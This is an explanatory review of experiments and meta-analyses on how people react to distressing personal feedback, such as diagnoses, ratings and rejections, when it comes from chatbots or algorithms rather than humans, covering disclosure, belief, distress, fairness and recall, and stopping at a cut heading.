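# How people react to distressing personal feedback from machines and from humans

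## What changes when a machine gives the bad news

Distressing personal feedback is unwelcome information about the person who receives it, such as a diagnosis, a risk result, a poor performance rating or a rejection. People used to get it from other people, face to face or by letter, but now they also get it from chatbots, automated reports and scoring algorithms. Researchers have compared human and machine sources, mostly by experiment, to learn whether the source changes what people reveal, what they believe, how much the news hurts and what consoles them. The source here is whoever or whatever the recipient believes produced or delivered the feedback.

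A 42-year-old woman in Türkiye could not follow the medical terms in her first biopsy report, so she uploaded it to a chatbot and asked for an interpretation. "I learned firsthand that I had cancer directly from there," she later told an interviewer. She made an appointment with her physician only after that. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed her, under the code name K17, and 19 other patients at one oncology clinic for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*. They recruited only patients who had used a chatbot since their diagnosis, so their study cannot show how often people learn they have cancer this way. But two recent polls each found that a third of American adults had used a chatbot for health questions, according to Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*.

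### Assessor, messenger and channel

K17 could fairly say that a machine told her she had cancer, because a chatbot put the verdict of her biopsy report into words she understood. The chatbot was the messenger. The assessor, the party that reaches the verdict, was human, since a biopsy report records what a pathologist saw in the tissue. The channel, the medium that carried the news, was text on a screen.

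Other patients in the same clinic meant something different by asking a machine. K03 noticed a mass in her chest one evening and asked ChatGPT for the good and bad possibilities before any clinician had examined her. ChatGPT did whatever assessing took place that night and also delivered the result. A machine may also do the assessing while a person delivers the result, as when a doctor explains a risk score that software has calculated. The patient may never learn about the software.

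These differences matter because people object to different parts. Someone who doubts that software can read a scan is objecting to the assessor. K16, a 49-year-old man with gastric cancer, objected to the messenger. He accepted that the chatbot and his physician might give the same answer, but he expected the physician to prepare him for it first, while "the machine tells me that directly." The channel also has an effect, because a person can reread a text or hear hesitation in a voice, whoever or whatever is at the other end. An experiment that compares a doctor in a room with a chatbot on a screen changes both the messenger and the channel, so either could explain the result.

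### The outcomes, and why they need separate names

Seven outcomes recur in the research. Self-disclosure is what people tell the source about themselves beforehand, especially anything embarrassing. Belief is whether they think the verdict is true. Distress covers reported stress, shame, anger and sadness, along with bodily signs such as a rise in the stress hormone cortisol. The other four are perceived fairness, compliance (whether people act on the verdict, such as by starting a treatment), recall of what they were told, and feeling supported.

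The word "acceptance" often blurs the differences between believing feedback, thinking it fair and complying with it. An employee can believe that a poor rating is accurate, think the procedure behind it unfair, and still work harder. Some studies measure such responses separately. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), on feedback to trainee teachers, has separate scales for fairness, usefulness, acceptance and negative emotion.

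*Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 163 healthy people went through a simulated consultation that contained bad news. Some dealt with a human physician, in person or by video. The rest dealt with what the researchers described as an AI physician, either a text chatbot or an animated avatar, which a hidden human controlled. The people who believed they were dealing with an AI reported less stress. But the chatbot group did worst on multiple-choice questions about the consultation, with 86% correct, compared with 93% for the in-person group, 94% for the avatar group and 96% for the video group. The difference between the chatbot group and the in-person group was not statistically significant, but its differences from the other two groups were.

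The same results also show why we need a separate term for the channel. The avatar group also believed its physician was an AI, but it remembered as much on those questions as the people who met a doctor. The poorer recall therefore seems to come from reading text, while stress was lower in both groups that believed they were dealing with an AI.

### Reading the numbers

Stress ratings in that experiment averaged 63.50 with the human physicians and 52.05 with the supposed AI. Whether that gap of 11.45 points is large depends on how much ratings vary from person to person. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, was about 25 in both groups, so the effect size is 11.45 divided by 25, or 0.46. Effect size is written *d*, or *g* when it includes a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.46, the two sets of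 ratings overlap a great deal, but a person picked at random from the human-physician groups would report more stress than one picked from the AI groups about 63 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the study has not shown a difference in either direction. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the interval for the stress result at about 0.15 to 0.77, so some reduction in stress is likely, but this experiment alone doesn't show whether it is slight or substantial. Pooling many studies narrows the range.

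### People may treat machines as people

Two bodies of theory make opposite predictions about how reactions change when feedback comes from a machine instead of a person. The older one, "computers are social actors", comes from the Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments in which experienced computer users evaluated computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. Reeves and Nass collected this work in *The Media Equation* (1996), whose title stands for "media equals real life". They argue that for nearly all of human evolution, only people gave praise or answered questions, so the brain reacts to such cues automatically and has no separate routine for machines. On this account, people react this way even when they know they are dealing with a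 machine. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), summarizing the research, notes that the effects appeared even when users denied that computers warranted social treatment.

The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts, tested them, told them their scores and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, some on the same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. People rate an interviewer's work more kindly when the interviewer is the one asking, and the students did the same for the computer. Their average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. If people also treat computers like people when receiving criticism or comfort, a machine's criticism should hurt about as much as a person's, and its sympathy should help about as much.

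That experiment had ten students in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average of 5.7 (effect size −0.03). Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, or that people today assume all computers are connected and were therefore polite on both machines. The ratings fit the second idea rather well, since both new groups scored at the level of the original polite group, although a comparison between students in different countries three decades apart is weak evidence. A null result with a plain desktop program also may not apply to a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes this argument because chatbots are still an emerging technology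 and give richer social cues, but so far this is an expectation rather than a finding.

Better support comes from stress research. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure, participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of stony-faced judges. Some laboratories have replaced the judges with computer-generated figures in virtual reality. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* reviews such studies and reports that the virtual version produced stress reactions comparable to those from the live one. Participants reacted this way even though the animated judges could not form an opinion of them, but they may still have supposed that a researcher was watching.

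### A machine has no mind to judge or to care with

The rival expectation is that people will feel less judged by a machine's criticism and less comforted by its kindness if they remember that it doesn't think less of them, mean any harm or feel sorry.

The part about judgement rests on social-evaluative threat, the stress of possibly being judged badly by another person. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, combined 208 laboratory studies to find out which kinds of stress raise cortisol. Performance tasks raised it when other people could judge the performance negatively or when the participant had no control over the outcome, and most when both were true. Unpleasantness alone did not explain the results. Dickerson and Kemeny argue that people protect their standing with others much as they protect their physical safety, and that the body responds to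 a threat to either.

Being judged usually involves having someone else present, and a later experiment separated the effects of the two. Dickerson, Mycek and Zaldivar (2008), in *Negative Social Evaluation, but Not Mere Social Presence, Elicits Cortisol Responses*, asked 89 students to give a five-minute speech on why they would make a good job applicant. Some spoke alone in a room, some in front of a critical two-person panel, and some while a research assistant typed at a computer and ignored them. Cortisol rose only in the students who faced the panel. Among them, it rose most in those who afterwards reported feeling ashamed, foolish or exposed, and the rise was not related to fear or sadness.

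For machines, much depends on whether people experience a chatbot as judging them, like the panel, or as merely present, like the assistant in the corner. The experiment doesn't show which. All the students knew that a tape recorder was running, and it did not trouble those who spoke alone, but a tape recorder does not evaluate people.

The theory also implies that hearing bad news from a machine should bring the most relief when the news is most shameful. A poor performance rating is a judgement of the person, and many people see a stigmatised diagnosis the same way. A malignant biopsy is mainly a threat to life, and that threat is the same whether a human or a machine delivers the result. Still, a patient who hears even a neutral diagnosis from a doctor is being observed. Mayer and colleagues suggest that dealing with a real human in their consultations made people anxious about being evaluated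 and about how they performed, and that this may partly explain why the supposed AI was less stressful.

The part about sympathy has support too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people found a reply less empathetic when it was labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. It also mentions people who prefer to talk to an AI because they want to avoid judgement. On the no-mind view, both results come from the belief that nobody is there. A patient who feels no embarrassment in front of a chatbot for that reason should also get little consolation from it.

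In Hoorn and Winter (2018), *Here comes the bad news*, participants who received bad health news from a robot doctor liked the doctor and the message more, and were readier to comply with the treatment, than those who received it from a human doctor. Expected quality of life was the same for both groups. If people treated machines and humans alike, there should have been no difference on any measure. If they were reacting to the robot's lack of a mind, they probably would not have liked it more. The comparison is less reliable because the data on the human doctor came from an earlier experiment by other researchers. The robot also looked like a little girl, which makes it a poor stand-in for machines in general.

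### The machine heuristic

People also apply a rule of thumb, called the machine heuristic, that machines are objective and discreet. The idea grew out of work by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who proposed that people judge the credibility of information partly through mental shortcuts, and that they use different shortcuts depending on whether they learn it came from a human or an algorithm.

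The heuristic should lead people to disclose more to a machine, because they assume it is discreet, and to believe its feedback more, because they assume it is objective. Its effect on distress is less obvious. An employee who gets a harsh review from a manager can decide that the manager dislikes her, but she can't explain a scoring program's verdict that way. A verdict that seems objective could therefore hurt more, even with no one there to look down on her. The heuristic is also only an assumption and can be wrong, for instance about discretion. Adam Rodman, an internist interviewed by Scientific American, advises patients to remove their names and Social Security numbers from anything they give a chatbot.

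### How the two expectations fare so far

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies that compared people's responses to a machine and to a human who performed the same role equally well. Negative numbers in the table mean a lower score for the machine.

| Response | Effect size (*g*) | 95% interval |
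|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting on its own intentions | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Pleasantness of one's own feelings | −0.23 | −0.57 to 0.12 |
| Reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

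The top rows support the no-mind view. People attribute less intention and responsibility to machines than to humans, and consider machines less competent even when both perform equally well. This last finding counts against the idea that the machine heuristic makes every verdict more believable. The bottom row supports Reeves and Nass and counts against the idea that people generally open up more to machines. The results for feelings are less clear, because the interval for pleasantness includes both zero and a medium-sized disadvantage for the machine. The studies therefore have not shown that the two sources feel the same.

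People were more satisfied with a machine than with a human when the two parties had opposing goals (0.49, from six studies). When the parties cooperated, it made no clear difference whether people dealt with a machine or a human. A rejection is closer to the first situation, but these results don't show how people react to a diagnosis.

These studies date from 2003 to 2024, and none used generative AI. For two kinds of response, the gap also clearly depended on whether participants encountered a machine or only imagined one. Participants held an imagined machine much less responsible than a human (−0.63), but when they encountered a machine, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance (−0.19, from three studies). They also rated the machine far below a human on qualities such as empathy, rapport and attention to their needs in studies that asked them to imagine the interaction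 (−0.71). In studies where they interacted with a partner in real time, the difference was 0.08, with an interval that included zero.

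## How experiments separate the source from the message

A real doctor and a real chatbot differ in more than their identity and the channel they use. The chatbot may also use gentler words or answer faster. If patients who hear from the chatbot are less upset, the reason could be identity, wording, speed or channel, so researchers call the comparison confounded.

Two reviews pooled teaching experiments that compared lessons using ChatGPT with lessons that did not, and reported effect sizes of 0.70 and 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour. The journal that published the second review has since retracted it over discrepancies that undermined confidence in its results. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) went back to the individual experiments and checked whether both groups had the same teaching methods, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. Often they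 did not, or the published article gave too little detail to tell, so students who did better with ChatGPT may have done so because they practised more.

The speed of feedback can matter even when the source stays the same. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave learners feedback on their programming, labelled as coming from an AI, after either five or sixty seconds. Those who waited sixty seconds wrote more complex programs (effect size 0.55), possibly because the pause gave them time to think. Wording is also hard to hold constant across sources. For *AI, Expert or Peer?*, researchers gave experts, students and a large language model (LLM, the kind of software behind ChatGPT) identical instructions to write 150 to 250 words of feedback. The experts averaged 249 words and the LLM 234, but the students averaged only 130.

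### The same words under different labels

The simplest way to separate the source from the message is to show everyone the same text, but tell some people that a human wrote it and others that a machine did. If researchers assign these labels at random, any reliable difference between the groups comes from what people think about the source.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) shows why a group with no label is worth adding. Participants rated how logical various comments were, some of which contained fallacies. Among participants who remembered their label correctly, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with a human label and 2.48 with an AI label. The same comments averaged 2.35 with no label, so the human label raised the ratings and the AI label changed them very little. Without an unlabelled group, an experiment on feedback can't show whether a gap between the two labels comes from distrust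 of machines or generosity towards people.

A label only works if people notice and believe it. In that experiment, only 67% of the people who saw a label crediting an AI and a human jointly could identify it afterwards. Results also depend on whether each person responds to both an AI and a human or to only one of them. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 comparisons of how consumers respond to AI and to humans, and found a modest average preference for humans (−0.21). Their online results give an average of −0.38 when the same people responded to both and −0.19 when each person responded to one. Seeing both probably draws attention to the difference. Patients usually get a result from one source, so −0.19 is the better guide to their reactions.

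### Crossing the label with the real author

Machines and people write differently, and experiments that use identical texts cannot measure the effect of that difference. To measure the effects of both the writing and the label, researchers can take texts by humans and texts by a machine, and label some of each as human-written and some as machine-written.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. People had written half of them and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the other half. Readers learned that the advice came from humans, that it came from an AI, or nothing about its origin. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they would be to receive it. The averages for the two labelled groups were:

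| Real author | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.91 |

A study that labelled everything honestly would have produced only two of these scores, 3.64 for human advice and 3.91 for AI advice. The AI's lead of 0.27 would have looked like a mild preference for machines. The mislabelled conditions show that the AI's text scored 0.49 points higher than the human text when readers thought a human had written both, and that labelling the AI's text as AI lowered its score by 0.22. Only the difference between the texts was statistically reliable. The effect of the label did not meet the researchers' strict threshold.

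The design has weaknesses. Festor and colleagues chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, and GPT-4 was instructed to sound human, so its lead may not carry over to an ordinary chatbot. They also excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what the instructions had told them. That left 268 people in the AI-label group but only 155 in the group without a label. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but losses this uneven can make them differ. Readers were also judging advice for somebody else, which is very different from reading feedback about themselves.

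### When people guess the source

Some researchers withhold the source and ask participants to guess it. This is realistic, since people often don't know whether an AI wrote the message they are reading. But participants' feelings about a message can influence their guess as well as result from it.

The trainee-teacher experiment in *AI, Expert or Peer?* illustrates the problem. Each of 273 students read one of 30 feedback messages about a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. Ten messages came from experts, ten from fellow students and ten from an LLM. The students guessed the source and then rated the message on scales from 1 to 10, imagining they had received it themselves. The table gives the average ratings in two ways, by who wrote the message and by who the reader thought wrote it.

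| Source | Fairness, by real source | Fairness, by guessed source | Negative feelings, by real source | Negative feelings, by guessed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 7.90 | 6.52 | 1.93 | 2.73 |
| Expert | 7.42 | 7.95 | 2.63 | 2.32 |
| Fellow student | 6.61 | 7.43 | 2.47 | 2.10 |

The LLM's messages scored highest of the three for fairness and lowest for negative feelings, but the messages that readers attributed to an LLM scored lowest for fairness and highest for negative feelings. The 1.38-point gap in fairness, between 7.90 and 6.52, does not necessarily mean that believing a machine wrote the feedback lowers its fairness score by that amount.

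That conclusion fails for two reasons. First, the two numbers come from mostly different messages. Of the 76 students who guessed "LLM", 45 were rating feedback that a human had written. Second, the students were randomly assigned messages, but they formed their own beliefs about who wrote them. A student who found the feedback curt or unhelpful may have guessed "LLM" for that reason. Students did use surface clues of some kind, since the messages they attributed to experts averaged 39 words longer than those they attributed to the LLM.

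The researchers dealt with the first problem by looking only at the 85 students who received LLM feedback. Students who thought a fellow student had written it rated its usefulness 1.22 points higher than those who correctly identified the LLM. Those who thought an expert had written it rated it 1.00 point higher, but that difference could have been chance. A student who dislikes a message may be quicker to suspect a machine, so the low rating may not be a result of the guess. The researchers argue that their comparison avoids this problem because all the messages came from the same pool, but two students can still react differently to the same message. Asking for the guess before the ratings doesn't help either, because the students had already read the feedback.

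There is separate evidence that believing feedback came from an AI can lower its ratings. *AI, Expert or Peer?* cites an experiment by Mertens and colleagues that randomly labelled AI-written feedback. Teachers rated it less credible, useful and fair when the label named an AI. This belief may well explain part of the gap in the table, but nobody can say how much. People who guess that an AI was involved don't always give lower ratings, however. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated conversations about health, and 62% recognised that an AI was involved. Those participants rated the conversations' credibility at 4.11 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human, a difference well within chance.

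The evidence on negative feelings is weaker still. After the researchers adjusted for message quality, age and gender, neither the actual source nor whether students guessed it correctly was reliably related to negative feelings. All the averages were also close to the bottom of the scale, which is unsurprising because the learning goal being criticized was not the students' own work.

The students also had to rewrite the learning goal using the feedback. They carried out 52% of the LLM's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of their fellow students'. Who they thought had written the feedback had no detectable relationship with the share of suggestions they carried out. In an analysis of 160 students, only the quality of the feedback, as scored by trained raters, predicted that share. Measuring only the fairness ratings would have made the guessed source seem more important to the students'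 behavior than it was.

### Live conversations and hidden operators

Labeling the source works for fixed texts, but people who get bad news usually have questions. In a Wizard of Oz study, participants can have a real conversation with what they are told is a machine, because a hidden human operates it. Mayer and colleagues used this method to stage bad-news consultations with a supposed AI physician.

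Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, used the method to study tutoring. Twenty-seven computer science students each had two sessions by text chat, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor". The same researcher played both. The students had to explain in plain English what short pieces of code did, and the tutor followed a protocol with ready-made phrases for common situations. An AI that typed at human speed would have looked suspicious, so the team said it had slowed the AI down to give students time to reflect.

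After ten students, the researcher playing the tutor worried that knowing the assigned role might bias the tutoring. From then on, the team used one account, called "Tutor", for both sessions, and the researcher no longer knew which role the student had in mind. A check of the chat logs found no clear change in the tutor's supportive or informal language after the switch.

Students gave the human tutor a median of 19 out of 24 for relatedness, a scale that covers liking the tutor and feeling cared about, and gave the AI tutor 16. Both tutors scored 10 out of 12 for how competent they made students feel. Because the researchers made four such comparisons, they required stronger evidence for each one, and no difference met that standard. In interviews, five students said they felt more pressure or anxiety with the human. One said that with an AI, "I feel like I could make so many mistakes and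 it ..."

Even a perfectly consistent operator can't hold a conversation constant, because people write differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Nine students said they were more sociable with the human tutor, and eight said they made more direct and specific requests of the AI. The tutor was therefore answering different messages in the two sessions, so the study did not compare reactions to identical words. Vu and colleagues also did not check whether students believed the cover story, and several students said that the human sounded like an AI. If some saw through it, the true effect of the tutor's identity could be larger than the study measured. The "AI" also had an experienced instructor's understanding, so the study shows how students react to a machine that tutors as well as a person, which may not be available to them.

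Chatbots now write well enough for researchers to reverse the deception and present a machine's feedback as a human's. Morris and Maes had 148 adults work through a four-part programming tutorial, and the same AI model gave all of them feedback on their code. Two groups knew that the feedback came from an AI. One received it after five seconds and the other after sixty. The third group was told that a human teaching assistant was reviewing their code, and also waited sixty seconds. The difference between the two groups that waited sixty seconds can't be due to speed.

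However, 23 of the 50 people in the third group said afterwards that they did not believe the teaching assistant was real. The other 27, including a few who were unsure, spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds for people who waited just as long for openly labelled AI feedback (effect size 0.61). This difference narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. The doubters did worse than the people who knew their feedback came from an AI, and wrote clearly less complex programs (effect size 0.77).

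A human reviewer may motivate people, and a false claim of one may put them off. But the researchers randomly assigned only the label, not whether people believed it, as in the trainee-teacher study. Someone who was losing interest might skim the feedback, write a simple program and also doubt that a person was reading their work. The believers and doubters were similar in age, programming experience and opinions of AI, which makes such explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The safest comparison keeps all 50 people in one group, and Morris and Maes note that the doubters pull its average down to or below that of the AI groups.

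In both studies, a human label had little effect on how people rated the feedback. In the programming tutorial, average helpfulness was 4.44 out of 5 among those who believed a human was responding and 4.21 in the AI group with the same wait, but the difference was not reliable. The findings differ on whether a human makes people feel more judged. A few of the tutored students said so, but the groups in the programming tutorial gave similar answers when asked whether they felt their work would be judged. An interviewer asked the tutored students to compare the two tutors they had met, which may have brought out a contrast that people with only one tutor would not notice. In both studies the feedback mixed corrections with encouragement, so neither shows how people react when the message is truly unwelcome.

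### Imagined encounters

Researchers can't ethically tell volunteers that they have cancer when they don't, so they can instead run a vignette study, in which they describe a situation and ask people how they would react. This lets them present a frightening diagnosis to hundreds of people and change a single detail, such as whether a doctor or a program made it.

The weakness of using imagined situations is that people have to predict their own feelings. *AI, Expert or Peer?* cites earlier research in which such scenarios produced reactions comparable to real ones to support its use of one. But it also acknowledges that imagining a situation may weaken emotional reactions, which would be a serious limitation in a study of distress.

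What people say about machines can also differ from what they do. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 327 studies of customers dealing with robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to rate machines below human staff, but chose machines and bought from them about as readily. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it, and shrinks as experiments become more realistic. Their individual results support this only weakly. Aversion was smaller in experiments that measured actual behaviour (−0.14, compared with −0.23 in the rest), but that difference could be due to chance, and aversion was no smaller in the few field experiments.

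### Pooling studies with matched partners

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove one confound from their meta-analysis by including only studies in which the machine and the human matched in task, role and performance, and could differ only in voice and appearance. Participants also had to take part in the exchange or imagine taking part, not just watch it. From 11,456 records, the team found 162 studies that met these criteria, and 146 of them supplied 468 effect sizes for the pooled results.

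Because of this rule, worse performance can't explain why people attributed less intention and responsibility to the machines. But robots also look different from people, which affects some judgements. Participants rated machines as clearly less competent when the human and machine partners looked different (−0.61), but when their appearances matched, the gap was −0.17 and could have been zero. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines in general may therefore be a reaction to how robots look.

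The large gap in empathy, rapport and similar qualities (−0.71) came from five vignette studies, and it disappeared in the twelve studies with real-time encounters (0.08). Based on the vignettes alone, one would expect patients to find a machine cold, but people who dealt with one did not rate it that way. The real-time result was similar whether a hidden human ran the machine, as in Wizard of Oz studies (0.12), or it ran by itself (0.02). This is some reassurance that Wizard of Oz findings apply to autonomous machines.

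Imagining may not explain the whole gap, because the type of question also mattered. Machines did worst on attention to customers' needs (−0.87, from three studies), while the results for empathy and rapport were unclear. Zhou and colleagues examined one study feature at a time, so if the vignette studies asked mostly about customer service, that could account for part of the gap.

The uncertain result for the pleasantness of people's feelings (−0.23) comes from only ten studies. The team calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. For feelings, the data fitted "no difference" only about 2.4 times better, which is too little to be conclusive, compared with about 13 times better for whether people acted on their trust in a partner. The studies of feelings also varied a great deal, so even a precise average might not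 describe any particular situation. The team did not specifically select studies involving bad news.

The team searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI experiments they found met their rule for inclusion. Reactions had already begun to change by then and may have changed further since. In Zehnle and colleagues' results, which cover research published up to 2023, people's emotional responses were much less favourable to AI than to humans in studies from 2015 to 2019 (−0.60), but the gap narrowed to −0.17 in studies from 2020 onwards.

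## What people disclose to a machine interviewer

A diagnosis depends partly on what the patient says. Someone who hides how much she drinks may get a reassuring result that is wrong, and often she hides it because she fears the result. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a cancer patient who doesn't mention side effects because she worries that her oncologist will lower her radiation dose and the cancer will progress. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in the US military. Service members know that the symptoms they report after a deployment go into their health records, and many expect to lose job placements or a security clearance over a mental health condition.

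Gratch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reluctance. Fear of self-disclosure makes people withhold information because they expect the listener to think badly of them. Impression management makes them choose and slant what they do say to look good. If a machine has no opinion of anyone, people should show less of both when they talk to it, which should improve the assessment even before anyone delivers it.

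### Computer forms and sealed envelopes

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more on a computer than in an interview or on paper. The advantage was larger when the comparison was with a face-to-face interview, when the questions were sensitive, and when the respondents were medical or psychiatric patients. It was smaller in the more recent studies but still present. In a 1973 study that Gratch and colleagues cite, people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than in person, and they preferred the computer interview.

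Some of this advantage doesn't depend on computers. People also admit to more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on a paper questionnaire they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. Gratch and colleagues describe a simpler method, in which the interviewer stays in the room but the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the envelope only prevents the interviewer from reacting on the spot and they know somebody will read the sheet later.

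Researchers in this field usually treat higher reported numbers of drinks or sexual partners as more honest. This is reasonable because few people have a motive to invent them, but the numbers alone can't confirm that the higher reports are more honest.

However, people say more to an interviewer who listens well and seems to care, which a form can't do. An animated interviewer that nods, smiles and asks follow-up questions might combine the privacy of a form with some of the warmth of a conversation. Gratch and colleagues based their experiment on this possibility.

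### An interviewer that may have someone behind it

The team recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, a classified-advertising website. Each had a spoken interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. The interview began with small talk, moved on to questions about symptoms, such as "How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?", and ended with a pleasant topic, such as what the person was most proud of. The character nodded and made remarks like "I'm sorry to hear that."

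The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would pick her lines from a set of recordings. In each group, a human operator actually ran the character in some sessions and software ran her in the rest. Participants were alone in the room in every session, and the researchers told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity.

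Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how afraid they had been of the interviewer noticing their faults. Another measured impression management through agreement with statements too flattering to be true of most people, and included a separate scale for self-deception. The last covered how easy the system was to use. The table gives the average total scores.

| Measure | Believed it was a computer | Believed a human ran it | Software really ran it | A human really ran it |
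|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | 66.29 | 69.03 |
| Ease of use | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged and did less to make themselves look good. Whether a human or software actually controlled the character had no detectable effect on either. It affected only ratings of the system, which were higher under human control, probably because the software made more mistakes. Neither belief nor actual control reliably affected self-deception, and belief did not reliably affect ease of use.

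Participants' beliefs about what was running the character had modest effects. The article reports an effect size of 0.75 for fear of being judged, but the accompanying test result implies about 0.39. The effect size for impression management is 0.37, and that difference was barely statistically significant. The analysis also left out at least 94 of the 239 people. Some failed to identify what they had been told was running the character, the software broke down in nine sessions, and in 21 others the operator found out what the participant believed. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

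Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. The same team's journal article came somewhat closer to measuring behaviour. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* that, in studies of this kind, people who believed they were dealing with a computer showed their emotions more intensely and were rated as more willing to disclose. USC, the team's university, announced that people had been more honest about their symptoms. Ratings of how open people seemed are weaker evidence than that claim suggests, because nobody knew what the participants had to hide.

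The human in this experiment was also unusual, because she was a stranger who watched from another room and could not speak in her own words. One participant said of the people supposedly listening in, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." People naturally hold back around an eavesdropper, and the same participant might have talked freely to a doctor. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden human observer makes people more guarded, but it did not compare a machine with a clinician whom the patient can see and has some reason to trust.

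### Anonymity and the absence of a human

People who talk to a machine may be identifiable, though they often assume that they are anonymous. For example, a soldier who fills in an official health form has no human in front of him, but his name is on the form. People can also be anonymous when they talk to a human, as callers to a confidential helpline are.

Anonymity alone can greatly increase how much people disclose. In a study by Warner and colleagues that Lucas and colleagues cite, soldiers anonymously answered the symptom checklist from the form that US service members fill in after a deployment. They reported two to four times as many mental health problems as the official forms had recorded. Neither version involved an interviewer, so the presence of a human can't explain the gap. Some of the gap could still come from who took part, because the researchers compared the 1,712 soldiers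 who volunteered for the anonymous version with the whole group of 3,502.

Lucas and colleagues added a virtual interviewer to this comparison. Their first study followed 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, though technical failures reduced the number to 24. Each soldier answered three questions about posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in three ways: on the official form, on an anonymous computer version of it, and in a conversation with the animated interviewer. The questions covered nightmares or unwanted memories, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. On average, the soldiers reported 0.25 of the three symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one, and 0.79 to the interviewer. They reported reliably more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. The two forms did not reliably differ, but a study of 24 people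 could easily miss a moderate effect of anonymity.

However, the questions were worded differently. The form asked for a yes or no, whereas the interviewer asked people to talk about any times they had recently felt jumpy. In a second study, the researchers used the interviewer's exact wording on the anonymous form and recruited 132 serving and former members of the military, of whom 126 completed both versions. They reported an average of 1.21 symptoms in the interview and 1.05 on the form, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. The difference was clear only among the half who had scored lower on a longer PTSD questionnaire, who reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. The other half reported almost exactly the same number both ways.

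Lucas and colleagues think this suggests that rapport encourages disclosure more than anonymity does, and that a virtual interviewer might find people whom questionnaires miss. Anonymity can't explain the difference, since the interview was if anything less anonymous than the form. A camera recorded it, although the researchers promised that nobody outside the team would see the video.

There are other explanations, though. Everyone filled in the anonymous form before the interview, so the form may have got them thinking about their symptoms. They also ticked boxes on the form but talked to the interviewer, and two coders then turned each spoken answer into a yes or a no. Most people can think of a recent time when they felt jumpy if asked to describe one. The coders agreed on every answer, but they may have counted experiences that the same person would not have ticked as a symptom, which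 could easily produce extra symptoms among people who have few. Neither study compared the answers with a clinician's diagnosis, so the additional reports could reflect PTSD that people had concealed on the form or ordinary experiences such as a bad night's sleep.

Neither study had a human interviewer, so they don't show whether it helped that the listener was a machine. A sympathetic person who promised the same confidentiality might have heard just as much. The results do suggest that people disclose more by talking than by ticking boxes, though the evidence from the larger sample is rather weak.

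### An imagined consultation

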